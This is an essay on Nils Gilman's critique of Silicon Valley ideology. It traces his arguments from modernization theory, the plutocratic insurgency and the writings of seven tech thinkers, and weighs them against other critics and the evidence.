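# Nils Gilman's critique of Silicon Valley's techno-utopian and techno-libertarian ideology

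## Who Nils Gilman is and the history he argues from

Nils Gilman is an American historian of ideas and a critic of Silicon Valley's political thinking. He argues that many leading technologists want to escape or replace the democratic state, and that they say almost nothing about who would hold power afterwards. His essays on the subject, some of them in his newsletter *Small Precautions*, draw on economic history since 1945, the technologists' own writings, and what happened when Elon Musk took over Twitter and then a cost-cutting office in the US government. His critique builds on his earlier work about a different group of clever people who thought they knew where history was going.

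Gilman has a doctorate in history from Berkeley but has spent much of his career outside history departments. He worked at software companies, including Salesforce, and as a scenario planner at the Global Business Network, a consultancy that imagined possible futures for its clients. He was also associate chancellor at Berkeley. He then helped to run the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and was still its chief operating officer in May 2025, according to the Hoover Institution's *Oral History Interview with Nils Gilman* (2025). A later profile, the World Health Summit's *Nils Gilman*, lists him as a senior advisor to the institute, deputy editor of its magazine *Noema* and research director of the Futurific Institute in Basel. He knows the world he criticizes but is hardly detached from it. In *Silicon Valley's Organic Intellectuals*, he includes Stewart Brand, a co-founder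 of the Global Business Network, among the thinkers he treats as typical of the Valley, and mentions that he has dealt with several of the others in person.

### Modernization theory

Gilman's first book, *Mandarins of the Future* (2003), is a history of modernization theory, a school of Cold War social science. Modernization theorists sorted countries into "traditional" and "modern" and held that experts could guide all societies along one path to modernity. They expected industry, literacy, city life, secular thinking and stable government to arrive more or less together, and they considered the United States the country furthest along.

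Modernization theorists took much of their vocabulary from the Harvard sociologist Talcott Parsons, whose prose Gilman calls "notoriously crookbacked". Parsons analysed social life through a few paired alternatives, which he called pattern variables. For example, an employer might judge an applicant by what she has done or by the family she comes from, and an official might apply one rule to everybody or one rule to his relatives and another to strangers. The modernization theorists labelled the first option in each pair "modern" and the second "traditional", which turned a scheme for describing any society into a scale for ranking all of them.

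The book follows the theory through three institutions. Parsons's Department of Social Relations at Harvard supplied the concepts. The Committee on Comparative Politics of the Social Science Research Council, where Gabriel Almond was the leading figure, applied them to the politics of newly independent states. The Center for International Studies at MIT turned them into advice for the US government. Its best-known member was the economic historian Walt Rostow, whose *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) laid out five stages from "traditional society" through "take-off" to "the age of high mass-consumption". Rostow subtitled it *A Non-Communist Manifesto* and deliberately set out to rival Marx by offering poor countries a different account of where their history would end.

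Gilman had planned a fourth case, on a committee at the University of Chicago that included the sociologist Edward Shils and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. He explains in his *Bibliographic Essay* (2004), an online guide to the literature, that the committee's papers were closed and that Shils had sealed his own until 2045. Gilman describes the Chicago group as somewhat more heterodox than the rest, so leaving it out may make the theory look slightly more uniform than it was.

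Historians disagree about why so many able people believed this. Robert Packenham, writing in 1973, traced American development policy to American values, and Michael Latham, in *Modernization as Ideology* (2000), saw an old sense of imperial mission restated in more inclusive terms. Gilman thinks Packenham described the national self-image accurately but missed how new it was. He calls it a "peculiar postwar product" rather than a timeless inheritance. He also argues that the confidence hid a good deal of worry, since Americans proposed their country as a model for the world just when they were unsure how to define it and had a serious ideological competitor. The historian Bram De Ridder, in his *Two-minute review* of Gilman's book, notes that American historians of the period thought nobody could copy the United States because it was unique, while the social theorists who read them took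 its uniqueness as a reason for everybody to copy it.

The theorists gained influence over policy when John F. Kennedy became president in 1961. Hunt (2001), in a review of an earlier history of the subject, names three programmes shaped by their ideas: the Alliance for Progress, which sent development aid to Latin America; the Peace Corps, which sent young volunteers abroad; and the Strategic Hamlet Program, which moved South Vietnamese peasants into fortified villages. Academics such as Rostow and the political scientist Lucian Pye promoted these programmes from inside or close to the administration. Rostow later became Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser. Joe McCue, a retired Air Force colonel, says in his review of Gilman's book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly* that Rostow made modernization theory the foundation of national security strategy.

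That is probably too strong. Washington was paying for much of France's war in Indochina in the early 1950s, and it backed the government in Saigon years before Rostow held any important office. Fear of communism would have been enough to bring the United States into Vietnam. The theory helps explain why Americans acted so confidently once they were there. Quandt makes roughly this point in his review of *Mandarins of the Future*, and he had studied at MIT under several of the people in the book. He remembers them as liberal, optimistic and centred on America, and he thinks their self-confidence led them astray, above all in Vietnam. De Ridder adds that the same outlook led policymakers to prefer "developmental dictatorships" to democracies they considered fragile. To someone who already knows where development is supposed to lead, a general who builds roads seems further along than a parliament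 that argues about them, and the harm he does seems a necessary part of progress.

The theory lost its academic standing within a few years. The Vietnam War discredited its best-known advocate, and Gilman calls "The Change to Change", a 1971 article by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, a "demolition" of the theory. The institutions that had housed it broke up in the early 1970s amid general disillusion. Gilman also points to a larger cause, the economic stagnation and rising commodity prices that hit the planned economies of the Soviet bloc and the managed capitalism of the West at about the same time. Both systems had rested their claims on steady growth. The Soviet bloc kept its economic model and collapsed in the late 1980s, while the United States gave up on full employment, let much of its manufacturing decline and bet on new technology. Gilman has since called the American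 order that broke up in those years the social modernist state, which justified itself by enlarging and protecting a middle class.

Gilman's *Bibliographic Essay* suggests that he did not want to reject everything the modernizers had stood for. He criticizes the "post-development" writers of the 1990s, who distrusted the idea of progress, and complains that most of them paid little attention to historical context. He also cites, without objection, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that good modernization needs democracy and equality as much as technique. Gilman seems to have wanted to keep the aim of a richer and more equal world but drop the claim that experts already know how to achieve it. This is a tentative inference from his remarks about other people's books.

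In *Modernization Theory Never Dies* (2018), published fifteen years after *Mandarins of the Future*, Gilman asked why policymakers still used a theory that academics had abandoned. He answered that the theory offers an optimistic account of history in which policy and intellectual elites play a flattering part. Gilman often explains a doctrine's appeal this way, but a doctrine can flatter its believers and still be true. Showing that modernization theory was false took separate work, which Huntington and the war had largely done.

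### High modernism and legibility

Gilman's other main tool comes from James C. Scott, a Yale political scientist who spent much of his career studying peasants. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott asked why so many large schemes to improve human life had ended badly.

Legibility is Scott's word for making a society simple and standard enough for officials to see and manage it from a centre. Villagers who all know each other can get by with first names and nicknames, but tax collectors from the capital and recruiting officers can't, so states made people take fixed surnames that passed from father to child. Standard forms of land ownership made fields legible in the same way. None of this is sinister in itself, since a state also needs to be able to find its citizens to vaccinate them.

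High modernism is Scott's name for the faith that experts and states can redesign society from above on scientific lines. Brasília, which Gilman also cites, is an example. Brazil's government built its new capital in the late 1950s on a thinly settled plateau, following a single plan. The plan put homes, offices and traffic in separate zones and left out ordinary streets with corners and shopfronts. The planners made no lasting provision for the labourers building the city, who put up their own settlements, and within a generation most of the population lived in areas the planners had not foreseen. Scott concluded that planned orders of this kind survive on unplanned activity that the planners ignore or try to suppress. He used the Greek word *metis* for the practical, local knowledge that such activity depends on, and he thought no central office could collect it.

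Scott argues that ambition and tidy maps lead to disaster only when an authoritarian state is willing to force the plan through and civil society is too weak to resist. His worst cases, such as the collectivization of Soviet farming, met both conditions. This helps explain how the ideas of the modernization theorists, who were mostly sincere liberals, could lead to coercion abroad. At home their reforms had to get past voters, courts and newspapers, but a peasant whom soldiers were moving into a strategic hamlet had no such protection. Gilman had drawn the connection himself in *Mandarins of the Future*, where he remarks that Communists and liberal capitalists must have looked much alike to a peasant, since both wanted "a centralizing, tax-collecting state charged with making its citizens legible and docile".

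Scott wrote in his book's introduction that large-scale capitalism, like the state, standardizes and simplifies, and that the state sometimes defends local variety against it. The difference he saw was that a firm's simplifications have to be profitable. He expected readers to take the book as a case against government and for markets, as they often have, and he tried to prevent it. So a critic can't use his argument against planners and assume that it doesn't apply to companies.

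### The Californian ideology

The technologists whom Gilman criticizes hold two beliefs that are easy to confuse. Techno-utopianism is the belief that technology will by itself solve humanity's main social and political problems. Techno-libertarianism is the belief that markets and technology should do most of what states now do, with little regulation or tax. Neither belief implies the other, since a Soviet planner could expect computers to abolish scarcity and want the state to own them all, while a libertarian could want a very small state and expect little from machines.

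The best-known account of how the two came together in California is *The Californian Ideology*, a 1995 essay in *Mute* magazine by the English media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron. They found two strands of thought in the Valley that ought to have conflicted. One came from the New Left of the 1960s and promised direct democracy online, where citizens would talk as equals in an electronic version of the Athenian marketplace. The other came from the free-market right, particularly the novelist Ayn Rand, whose heroes are inventors and industrialists held back by lesser people.

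Technological determinism, the view that new machines bring about new kinds of society whatever anybody decides, let the same person believe in both the commune and the market. Someone who thinks computer networks will dissolve every hierarchy on their own doesn't have to choose between the two, and doesn't need a political programme. On this view, the only thing that can still go wrong is interference, most likely by the government. Hope about technology then becomes a case against the state, which a former hippie and a venture capitalist can both accept.

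Barbrook and Cameron replied that public money had paid for much of the early internet and that public works had made parts of California habitable. Their objection shows that the believers had their own past wrong, but a consistent libertarian could accept every fact in it and still argue that the state is no longer needed.

Barbrook has described the essay as a "critique of dotcom neoliberalism", and in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, an interview with Schneider (2023), he discusses the inspiration he took from Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology*, itself a polemic. He and Cameron read magazines and manifestos and did not survey engineers. Still, their diagnosis has lasted. A quarter of a century later, *The Californian Ideology Revisited* (Uluorta and Quill, 2022) again puts a commitment to technological determinism at the ideology's root. It is less clear whether the Valley has a single outlook.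 When the academic blog Crooked Timber ran a seminar on the subject in 2023, its organizers hedged with "ideology or ideologies", and the contributors did not agree on what kind of thing it was, with one title calling it a religion and another a personality disorder.

### Exit and voice

The last terms, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, a school or a government that people rely on gets worse, they can exit by leaving, or use voice by staying and trying to change it from within. Economists had mostly focused on exit and political scientists on voice, and Hirschman wanted to know how each affects the other.

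Hirschman's most useful finding is that easy exit can weaken voice. When a public school declines, the parents who care most about education and can afford a private school are the first to move their children. They are also the parents who would have complained most at meetings, so once they have gone, the school faces less pressure to improve and the remaining families are worse off. Exit disciplines an institution that depends on its customers' money and has time to respond, but an institution that can carry on regardless may be glad to see its critics go. Hirschman also noticed that Americans are particularly fond of leaving. Many of their ancestors had left Europe, and for a long time those who disliked their neighbours could move west.

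Technologists applied Hirschman's idea of exit to the state itself. Gilman defines exit in their sense as the ability to opt out of failing systems and join new ones. The parents in Hirschman's example had another school to go to, but people who want to leave the nation-state must first build the alternative. The modernization theorists also thought they could build a society to a design. Yet they wanted stronger states, and Rostow would have been baffled by the suggestion that progress meant leaving the state. It is therefore unclear whether today's technologists are the heirs of the mid-century planners or their opponents.

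## The argument from economic history: why the very rich withdraw from the state

The mid-century planners assumed that elites would want a strong state. Gilman explains most fully why many elites stopped wanting one in *The Twin Insurgency*, his June 2014 essay in The American Interest. He argues that drug cartels, traffickers and other criminals are weakening the state from below while the very rich weaken it from above. The rich do this through a plutocratic insurgency, a campaign to reduce the state's power to tax and regulate them without overthrowing it.

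The phrase came from Robert Bunker, a security analyst who worked with the US Army War College. Bunker (2014), in *Not Your Grandfather's Insurgency*, says that he identified the phenomenon in 2011. He and Gilman then discussed it privately. Gilman (2012), in *Plutocratic Insurgency*, a blog post of 5 September, published some notes from the exchange and credited Bunker with the term. Bunker reposted the notes in *Small Wars Journal* the next day. His preface lists Gilman's earlier work on "deviant globalization", the illegal side of world trade, among his influences, so each man drew on the other's work. Bunker (2018), in *Research Guide*, explains that the 2014 essay began as the foreword to a book he edited with his wife.

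This military background explains the odd use of "insurgency" for something that lawyers and lobbyists do. In 1993 the strategist Steven Metz predicted "commercial" insurgencies, whose members would fight for wealth rather than justice. Bunker split Metz's category into criminal and plutocratic insurgencies, and Gilman supplied the history.

### How the state lost the rich

Gilman starts with the social modernist state and its promise to the middle class. He dates this kind of state from 1945 to 1971 and finds it in nearly every country, capitalist or communist. Non-communist governments taxed the rich to pay for schools, pensions and health care for everyone, and the rich mostly accepted it. Gilman thinks the Cold War helped, because rich people who could imagine a communist government had a reason to keep other people content. He doesn't claim that these states lived up to their ideals,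 and he concedes in a footnote that wealthy Americans had been resisting unions, taxes and regulation since the New Deal.

The bargain broke down during the stagnation of the 1970s, and in the early 1980s many of the poorer countries that had tried to industrialize fell into a debt crisis. The British and American governments turned to privatization and deregulation, then pressed the same programme on poor and formerly communist countries under names such as "structural adjustment". The collapse of communism in 1989 also removed the rival that had kept the rich moderate.

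Meanwhile the sources of great wealth were changing. Gilman argues that the industrialists of a century ago sold mostly to their own countrymen, and so needed them to earn enough to buy things. The typical new fortune comes from technology or finance, which sell to the whole world and employ comparatively few people, so its owner can prosper while the middle class at home declines.

Gilman cites the economist Thomas Piketty in support. But Piketty's best-known explanation of rising inequality is that returns on capital tend to exceed economic growth, which would enrich factory owners as well as hedge fund managers. Not every technology fortune fits the pattern either, since Amazon employs more than a million people, many of them in warehouses.

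Some of the new rich also came to think of themselves differently. Gilman describes a group, chiefly financiers, who believe they made it on their own, despite the loafers and parasites around them. They see themselves as "makers" and nearly everybody else as "takers", in the vocabulary of Ayn Rand's admirers, and they regard a tax bill as organized theft.

People who think this way and can afford it start to buy for themselves what the state used to provide. They live in gated communities, fly in private jets and send their children to exclusive schools. Each choice may be innocent, but they then ask why they should pay for public services they never use, and campaign for lower taxes. The services get worse, which gives them and the slightly less rich another reason to withdraw.

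### The loop in numbers

As an invented example, suppose a town has a hundred families with one child each and funds its schools through a tax. Ten rich families pay $40,000 a year each, twenty comfortable families pay $12,500, and the other seventy pay $5,000. The tax raises $1 million, or $10,000 per child.

The ten rich families then move their children to private schools. As long as they keep paying the tax, the public schools are better off, with the same $1 million for ninety children, or about $11,100 each. But the rich families are now paying $40,000 each for something they don't use, so they campaign for an exemption. Once they win it, revenue drops to $600,000, or about $6,700 per child.

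The comfortable families had been paying $12,500 for a $10,000 education, which they might have tolerated. Now they pay the same for a $6,700 education, and if they were also exempt, they could spend the whole $12,500 on their own child. So they campaign for an exemption, get it and leave too. The remaining seventy families raise $350,000, or $5,000 per child, which is half the original amount.

The financial damage in this town comes from the exemptions rather than from private schooling itself, although Hirschman would point out that the public schools have also lost their most influential parents. Gilman also emphasizes the refusal to pay. For him, the insurgency has arrived when the rich revolt against paying for services they never plan to use.

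Seventy families out of a hundred lose by all this, and they could vote the exemptions down. Gilman gives several reasons why they don't. Since the 1970s, he says, the middle classes have lost faith in the state as an honest provider and so no longer organize to defend it, which he thinks explains why the Occupy protests achieved so little. He adds that the rich fund think tanks that argue for cuts, use economic crises to push austerity through, and threaten to move their capital elsewhere. These reasons are plausible, but his argument depends on some such explanation, because otherwise voters would end the loop at the next election.

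### Plutocrats and criminals

Gilman distinguishes plutocratic insurgents from revolutionaries, who want to seize the state and use it to remake society, and from kleptocrats, who use it to rob the population. A working state is useful to the insurgents so long as it leaves them alone. They rely on the infrastructure, education and health care that earlier generations paid for, while trying to cripple the parts of government that tax and regulate them. Gilman admits that insurgency and kleptocracy can overlap in practice.

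Gilman pairs the plutocrats with criminals because he thinks they want much the same thing. The Zetas, a Mexican cartel, want territory where the police can't interfere with their business, but they don't want to govern Mexico. He traces the criminals' opportunity to the same policies that freed the rich. Structural adjustment cut public services and wages in poor countries just as it opened their borders to trade, which gave many people a reason to smuggle and a way to do it. Some criminal groups began providing justice and health care themselves, and local people came to see them as the real authority. The middle classes, who have neither the plutocrats' money nor the gangsters' ruthlessness, lose out to both groups.

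The economist Branko Milanovic, in *The two insurgencies* (2016), found the argument compelling. He thought none of its parts was new, and that its strength lay in how Gilman combined them. He gives his own example of a man who flies by private jet and hides money in the Bahamas and a people-smuggler in Mali, who both respond to the state's withdrawal and help make it permanent.

Milanovic's main addition to Gilman's argument is the role of an ideology of getting rich by any means. Once people measure success only in money, they stop asking how anyone made it, and corruption at the top then gives people at the bottom a justification for crime. If a president can sell favours, he asks, why shouldn't a drug lord sell his goods? He disagrees with Gilman only about calling just the insurgency from below "criminal".

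The opposite complaint seems at least as strong. Cartels murder people, whereas a billionaire who moves his profits to a tax haven may be breaking no law. Bunker himself notes that plutocratic insurgency has been relatively free of violence. The remedies differ too, since a legislature can close a tax loophole by passing a law but can't eliminate a cartel that way. "Insurgency" also suggests a coordinated campaign, while much of the loop Gilman describes would work just as well if thousands of families each chose a school independently.

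In *Plutocrats Are Only Part Of A Larger Problem*, a critique of a later essay collection on the subject, Hawkins (2020) complained that arguments about income inequality had crowded out discussion of national security. He thought Gilman was the stronger voice in the partnership with Bunker, although Gilman had not edited the book.

At least one person, Ross Ulbricht, belonged to both insurgencies. He ran Silk Road, an online drug market, and a book club. As a writer in American Affairs recounts, he assigned the club's members the anarchist libertarian Murray Rothbard to read and presented the market as an exit from ordinary politics. The FBI arrested him in 2013.

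### Microsovereignties

Gilman expects both insurgencies to break up the national territory into what he calls microsovereignties, enclaves with their own rules and services. His standard example among the rich is a gated community with its own guards, shops and schools. Tax havens and special economic zones, where a government suspends some of its usual taxes or labour laws, create a similar separation by law. The criminal version is a district that police don't enter. A person's rights then depend on where she is and what she can pay, although citizenship is supposed to give everybody in a country the same rights. Each exception also encourages somebody else to demand one. Balaji Srinivasan later proposed creating microsovereignties deliberately in his plan for a "network state", in which online communities would buy land and govern themselves.

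Gilman doubts that such an order could last, for two reasons. First, crossing between enclaves is expensive, because people must keep finding out whose rules apply and whom they have to satisfy, and they end up paying lawyers in the rich enclaves and gangsters in the poor ones. Second, an enclave that holds its customers and guards by money alone can lose them to another that makes a better offer.

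A libertarian would call that second problem competition and welcome it. David Gordon (2023) makes this reply to a similar argument by the historian Quinn Slobodian. In a *Book Review* for the *Quarterly Journal of Austrian Economics*, Gordon says he thinks Slobodian underrates how far competition can relieve the problems Slobodian fears. The point is fair for people who can move, but the seventy families in the invented town have nowhere better to go, and no enclave is competing for them.

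In 2014 Gilman was writing about the global super-rich in general. His list of insurgents included tax-haven lawyers, currency speculators and mining magnates, and he named no technology executive. He made the connection to Silicon Valley in a 2025 post, *Revisiting the Plutocratic Insurgency*. He grants there that parts of the 2014 essay have dated, but thinks he got the disposition of the "tech-libertarian broligarch class" about right. His support for this is mostly a long extract from the essay, including the line about financial elites. He adds that Elon Musk's cost-cutting office, DOGE, has exposed this disposition. But DOGE seems a poor example, because it is inside the government and Gilman defines the insurgents as people who don't want to take over the state.

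The post also warmly recommends Slobodian's *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023), which follows radical libertarians from the economist Milton Friedman to the investor Peter Thiel as they look for places where capitalism can escape democratic control, beginning with Hong Kong in the 1970s. The book gives Gilman a record, which his essay lacked, of named people who wanted microsovereignties and said why.

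These people may not be the reason such places exist. Fredona and Reinert (2024), in *In the Zone*, a review essay by two historians at Harvard Business School, point to a gap between Slobodian's portraits of market radicals and the economic reality of the zones. They link the recent spread of zones to governments' pursuit of industrial growth through exports. China opened its zone at Shenzhen in 1980 to attract foreign investment, and the Communist Party never gave up control of it. A reviewer in The American Prospect adds that capitalism and nation-states developed together and still collude on a large scale. A special zone can therefore be a tool of the state as easily as a place outside its control, and Gilman's essay offers no way to distinguish the two.

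### States that push back

Gilman's footnote on the large emerging economies is the best evidence that the story he tells was not inevitable. Russia had a huge plutocratic insurgency in the 1990s, he writes, until Vladimir Putin broke the first generation of oligarchs. In Brazil, social democratic governments had narrowed inequality since 2000. China's rich depended on the Communist Party and were politically insecure, so they sought favours from the state instead of rebelling against it. India showed many of the classic symptoms of a plutocratic insurgency. All four countries faced the same global markets and the collapse of the communist alternative, but their politics led to different results.

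The Russian case is more complicated than Gilman suggests. He calls Putin's victory a successful counterinsurgency, but Milanovic sees no difference between how Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an oil magnate whom Putin's government jailed, and Arkady Rotenberg, an associate of Putin's, became billionaires. In Milanovic's view, one group of looters replaced another, so a state can defeat its plutocrats without giving anything back to the middle class.

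Governments can also compel technology companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Illusion of Tech Exit* (2025) opens with the example of Yahoo. In 2000, Yahoo's American site carried Nazi memorabilia for sale, which French law forbade. A French court told the company to act, and its co-founder Jerry Yang called the idea of filtering users by nationality "very naïve". The court then threatened a fine of 100,000 francs a day (about $13,300, according to Internet Library, a digest of internet law), and Yahoo banned such items from its auctions. Within a few years, it had agreed to block sensitive material in China and had given the Chinese authorities the identity of a dissident journalist, who went to prison.

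The French threat was weaker than it looked. EDRi (2006), a European digital rights group, reported that the majority in a US appeals court thought it "extremely unlikely" that anyone could impose a penalty on Yahoo's American operations. Yahoo probably gave way because it wanted to do business in France, and it certainly wanted to do business in China. A government can therefore use access to its market to make a company obey, whether it wants to protect the victims of Nazism or track down a journalist.

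That is evidence against the view that the internet has put companies beyond the reach of states. It counts less against Gilman's argument, which is mainly about tax. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover about €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland, which had long attracted multinationals with low taxes, sided with Apple and challenged the order in court. The Commission finally won, but not until 2024.

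Gilman's essay synthesizes other people's work and has no systematic data of its own. A synthesis can show that events happened in the right order and that one mechanism could connect them. Testing whether the mechanism operates would require a comparison, for example of cities where rich families left the public schools at different times, to see whether taxes fell afterwards. The broad figures do not clearly support his argument. Across the rich democracies, public social spending was a larger share of national income in the 2010s than in 1980. He could reply, perhaps correctly, that older populations need more care, so a government can spend more and still do less for each person, but he would have to show this.

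Gilman's evidence is weakest on motive. He infers what the new rich believe from the popularity of Ayn Rand's novels, journalism about wealthy people and the think tanks they fund. But lower taxes appeal to people of every philosophy, and a billionaire can lobby for them without objecting to democracy. What leading technologists have written is better evidence of whether they object to it.

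## The argument from texts: seven Silicon Valley thinkers and the question of power

Gilman's essay *Silicon Valley's Organic Intellectuals* examines the writings of seven men whose ideas he considers characteristic of the Valley. He accuses all but one of them of describing a new society while avoiding the question of who would run it. Gilman published the essay in his newsletter in mid-2025, probably around the beginning of August. It was not in his archive in mid-April, and a reader's comment below it links to a post of 6 August.

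### Gramsci's organic intellectuals

The title comes from Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist whom Mussolini's government imprisoned in 1926. Gramsci wanted to know why people accept the rule of a class whose interests differ from their own. He thought a ruling class uses force but also persuades others to accept its outlook as common sense. He called this leadership by consent "hegemony" and thought that intellectuals do much of the persuading. Priests and professors usually help the dominant class, although they like to think they stand above all classes. An organic intellectual comes from a particular class, shares its working life and puts its interests into words.

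Gilman applies the term to founders and investors because their theories grow out of their businesses. Balaji Srinivasan, for example, invests in cryptocurrency and argues that it makes new kinds of state possible. The political scientist Henry Farrell makes the same point in *No Exit Opportunities*, a 2024 essay in American Affairs, where he describes a business model that "mistakenly fancies itself a political philosophy". Farrell thinks these men are often sincere, and that their sincerity makes it harder for them to see where their ideals and their investments conflict.

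Gilman remarks that Gramsci was mainly interested in the working class. The critic Evgeny Morozov also uses Gramsci's term "organic intellectuals" in *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley*, an essay for The Ideas Letter, and finds it bitterly funny that capital has produced them faster than socialists could. But Gramsci's first example was the capitalist entrepreneur, who brings with him the engineer, the economist and the organizers of a new culture. The term therefore suits venture capitalists better than either critic suggests.

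Gilman's definition of the class is a bigger problem. He defines it by a shared ethos, technical skill and a belief in technology rather than by the usual economic categories. But if shared beliefs define a class, we learn nothing new from finding that its intellectuals express those beliefs. Gramsci's idea explains something only if the class has material interests that other people don't share. Founders and investors do have such interests, and their employees may not share them.

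### Brand, Kelly and Goertzel

Three of the seven are mainly techno-utopians. Stewart Brand is the oldest, and his *Whole Earth Catalog* supplied the communes of the late 1960s with tools and ideas. The Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* recounts that he welcomed the computer early and said its spread to ordinary people was perhaps the best news since psychedelics. He wants a civilization that adapts continually without anyone planning the whole. His theory of "pace layering" divides civilization into layers that change at different speeds, with fashion and commerce near the fast end and governance, culture and nature at the slow end. Experiments happen in the fast layers, and the slow layers limit the damage they do.

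Gilman's claim that his seven thinkers regard the existing state as obsolete seems wrong about Brand. In *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999), Brand warns that commerce without watchful governance easily turns into crime. Brand also advised Jerry Brown, the governor of California, as one of Gilman's readers pointed out.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, treats technology as something close to a living thing with tendencies of its own. He hopes for "protopia", a world that gets slightly better every year, and expects new ways of governing to emerge from networks. Nobody in particular seems to hold authority in this future. But in *The Bottom Is Not Enough* (2008), Kelly himself looked at how Wikipedia worked and concluded that a crowd needs some direction from the top, though not much.

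Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who wants artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle any intellectual task, to grow out of a worldwide network. His company SingularityNET runs a marketplace for AI services on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep so that none can alter it alone. The marketplace is meant to prevent any state or firm from monopolizing AI. Holders of SingularityNET's digital token can vote on some decisions, as they did in 2024 on merging it with the tokens of two other projects. But people who lose their jobs to the network have no say in it unless they own tokens.

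### Srinivasan, Thiel, Andreessen and Yarvin

The other four want private institutions to take over much of what democratic governments do. Srinivasan started from Hirschman's idea of exit in a 2013 speech, *Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit*. One of his examples was the eight engineers who left their employer in 1957 and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. The example fits the idea less neatly than he suggested, because the engineers first tried what Hirschman called voice by asking the firm's owner to replace their boss, and left after he failed to do so.

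Srinivasan's book *The Network State* (2022) describes, in the same spirit, how to leave a country. An online community forms around a shared moral commitment, raises money for land in several places and keeps a public count of its members, income and property. Once those numbers are large enough, the community asks existing states for diplomatic recognition. *No Mods, No Masters* (Sobel and Grimmelmann, 2025) quotes his full definition, which includes "a recognized founder" and a government limited by a "social smart contract", an agreement written into software. Srinivasan says that a state, like a company, needs a leader, especially early on. Gilman's summary mentions distributed consensus but leaves out the founder.

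Srinivasan calls this arrangement "100% democracy" because every member has chosen to join, whereas an ordinary democracy lets 51 percent overrule 49. But suppose a thousand people join and the founder later wants to double the fees. If 510 agree and 490 object, the majority again overrules the minority, who must pay or leave. Leaving is easy for someone who has only an account, but much harder for someone who has bought a house there and put her children in the local school.

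His favourite example of bad regulation is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines Americans can buy. He thinks more people have died because it delayed good drugs than have been saved because it stopped bad ones, and he proposes a zone where people could trade any medical product "without third party interference". Patients who were sold fake medicine there would presumably want a regulator to step in.

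Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the data-analysis company Palantir, has been blunter about democracy. In *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), he wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He suggested that libertarians might escape politics in cyberspace, in outer space or on the ocean, where "seasteads" would float beyond any government's reach. In *Zero to One* (2014), he praises monopoly because a company without close competitors can afford to plan for the long term. Gilman reads him as wanting visionary technologists to build the future free of democratic constraints, and these texts support that reading. Thiel is nevertheless an odd libertarian, since Palantir sells its software to security agencies.

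Gilman is less accurate about Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He says Andreessen wants the state to become largely irrelevant. Yet in *It's Time to Build* (2020), Andreessen challenged the left to prove that the public sector could build better hospitals, schools and cities. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) calls for an America with a strong economy and strong armed forces, a goal that seems to require a state.

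The manifesto is openly hostile to regulation. Andreessen includes "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" in a long list of enemies, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had nobody held it back, "a form of murder". He says that more technology can solve any "material problem", but also that he and his allies are not utopians. The word "material" excludes political problems, such as who gets what and who may stop whom, most of which he leaves to the market. Borrowing from the economist David Friedman, he writes that people act for love, money or force, and since love doesn't scale and force has failed, "let's stick with money". But markets also depend on force, because someone has to make cheats pay what they owe.

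Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who used to blog as Mencius Moldbug, gives the most detailed answer to the question of power. He wants to replace democracy with a state that works like a company, under a chief executive whom nobody inside the country can overrule. Shareholders would appoint this ruler and could dismiss him, and Yarvin suggested putting cryptographic locks on the army's weapons so that the ruler couldn't turn them against the shareholders. Residents would be customers who couldn't vote but could move to a competing state. Gilman finds the proposal chilling but candid.

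The seven disagree about a great deal. Goertzel builds his network to prevent a monopoly and Andreessen's manifesto attacks monopolies, but Thiel advises founders to create one. Brand relies on slow institutions to restrain fast ones, while Andreessen regards most of that restraint as the enemy. A reader of Gilman's essay objected that the newer tech right consciously rejects Brand and the *Wired* of the 1990s, much as American ex-communists turned on communism. Gilman appears to have replied, defending "lumping before splitting" on the grounds that all seven are hostile to the high modernist state.

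### High modernism without the state

Gilman thinks these men are as ambitious as Scott's planners and take just as reductive a view of human beings. The difference he sees is that they propose networks people can choose to join and leave, rather than a plan imposed from one centre, and would replace officials with software. Kelly and Brand also value the practical, unplanned knowledge that Scott accused planners of ignoring.

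The Valley's thinkers still want legibility, but of a new kind. The tax collectors Scott describes needed surnames and land registers. Srinivasan's network state would hold its census on a blockchain, where members could check the figures and foreign governments could see how large the community had grown. In principle, this gives ordinary people some of the knowledge that states used to keep in their files. But the founder, an employer or a hostile tax office could read the same record, so it doesn't necessarily make members freer.

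Farrell sees much more continuity with the planners. In *Silicon Valley's thing about Great Men*, an early 2025 post on his newsletter Programmable Mutter, he takes up the writer Jasmine Sun's question of why so many people in tech own *Seeing Like a State*. He thinks many of them misread it as a case against government, as Scott had feared, and miss its attack on a drive for efficiency that they share. Farrell says that Elon Musk epitomizes the military engineer's "bulldozing habit of mind", a phrase Scott had quoted for the wish to clear the ground and start again on straight lines.

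Musk isn't one of Gilman's seven, although Gilman treats his time at Twitter and in government as the closest example of their ideas in practice. The two critics can probably both be right, because Srinivasan and Thiel wrote about exit when they had no government to direct or dismantle, whereas Musk was given charge of a government office. Other critics think the ambition to run public institutions now matters more than the wish to leave them. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), the legal scholar Julie Cohen argues that tech oligarchs are rebuilding finance and public administration to make them easier to control directly.

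Another of Gilman's readers doubted that the Valley's thinkers meant what they said about decentralization, and thought their plans would only move central power from the East Coast to a different small group on the West Coast. Venture capital gives this view some support, since nine firms raised nearly half of the money that American venture funds took in during 2024. But Brand's early hopes were sincere. Computers did reach ordinary people, and anyone can now publish to the world. A few companies came to own the places where most people publish, partly because large networks are more useful than small ones, and that would have happened even if everyone involved had been sincere.

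### Who decides and who answers

In Gilman's view, the seven seldom explain how their societies would settle conflicts, protect minorities or act together without some legitimate authority. They sidestep who decides, who benefits and who is responsible "when things inevitably go awry". He suspects that they expect software to make politics unnecessary, and says they often get annoyed when anyone raises the subject.

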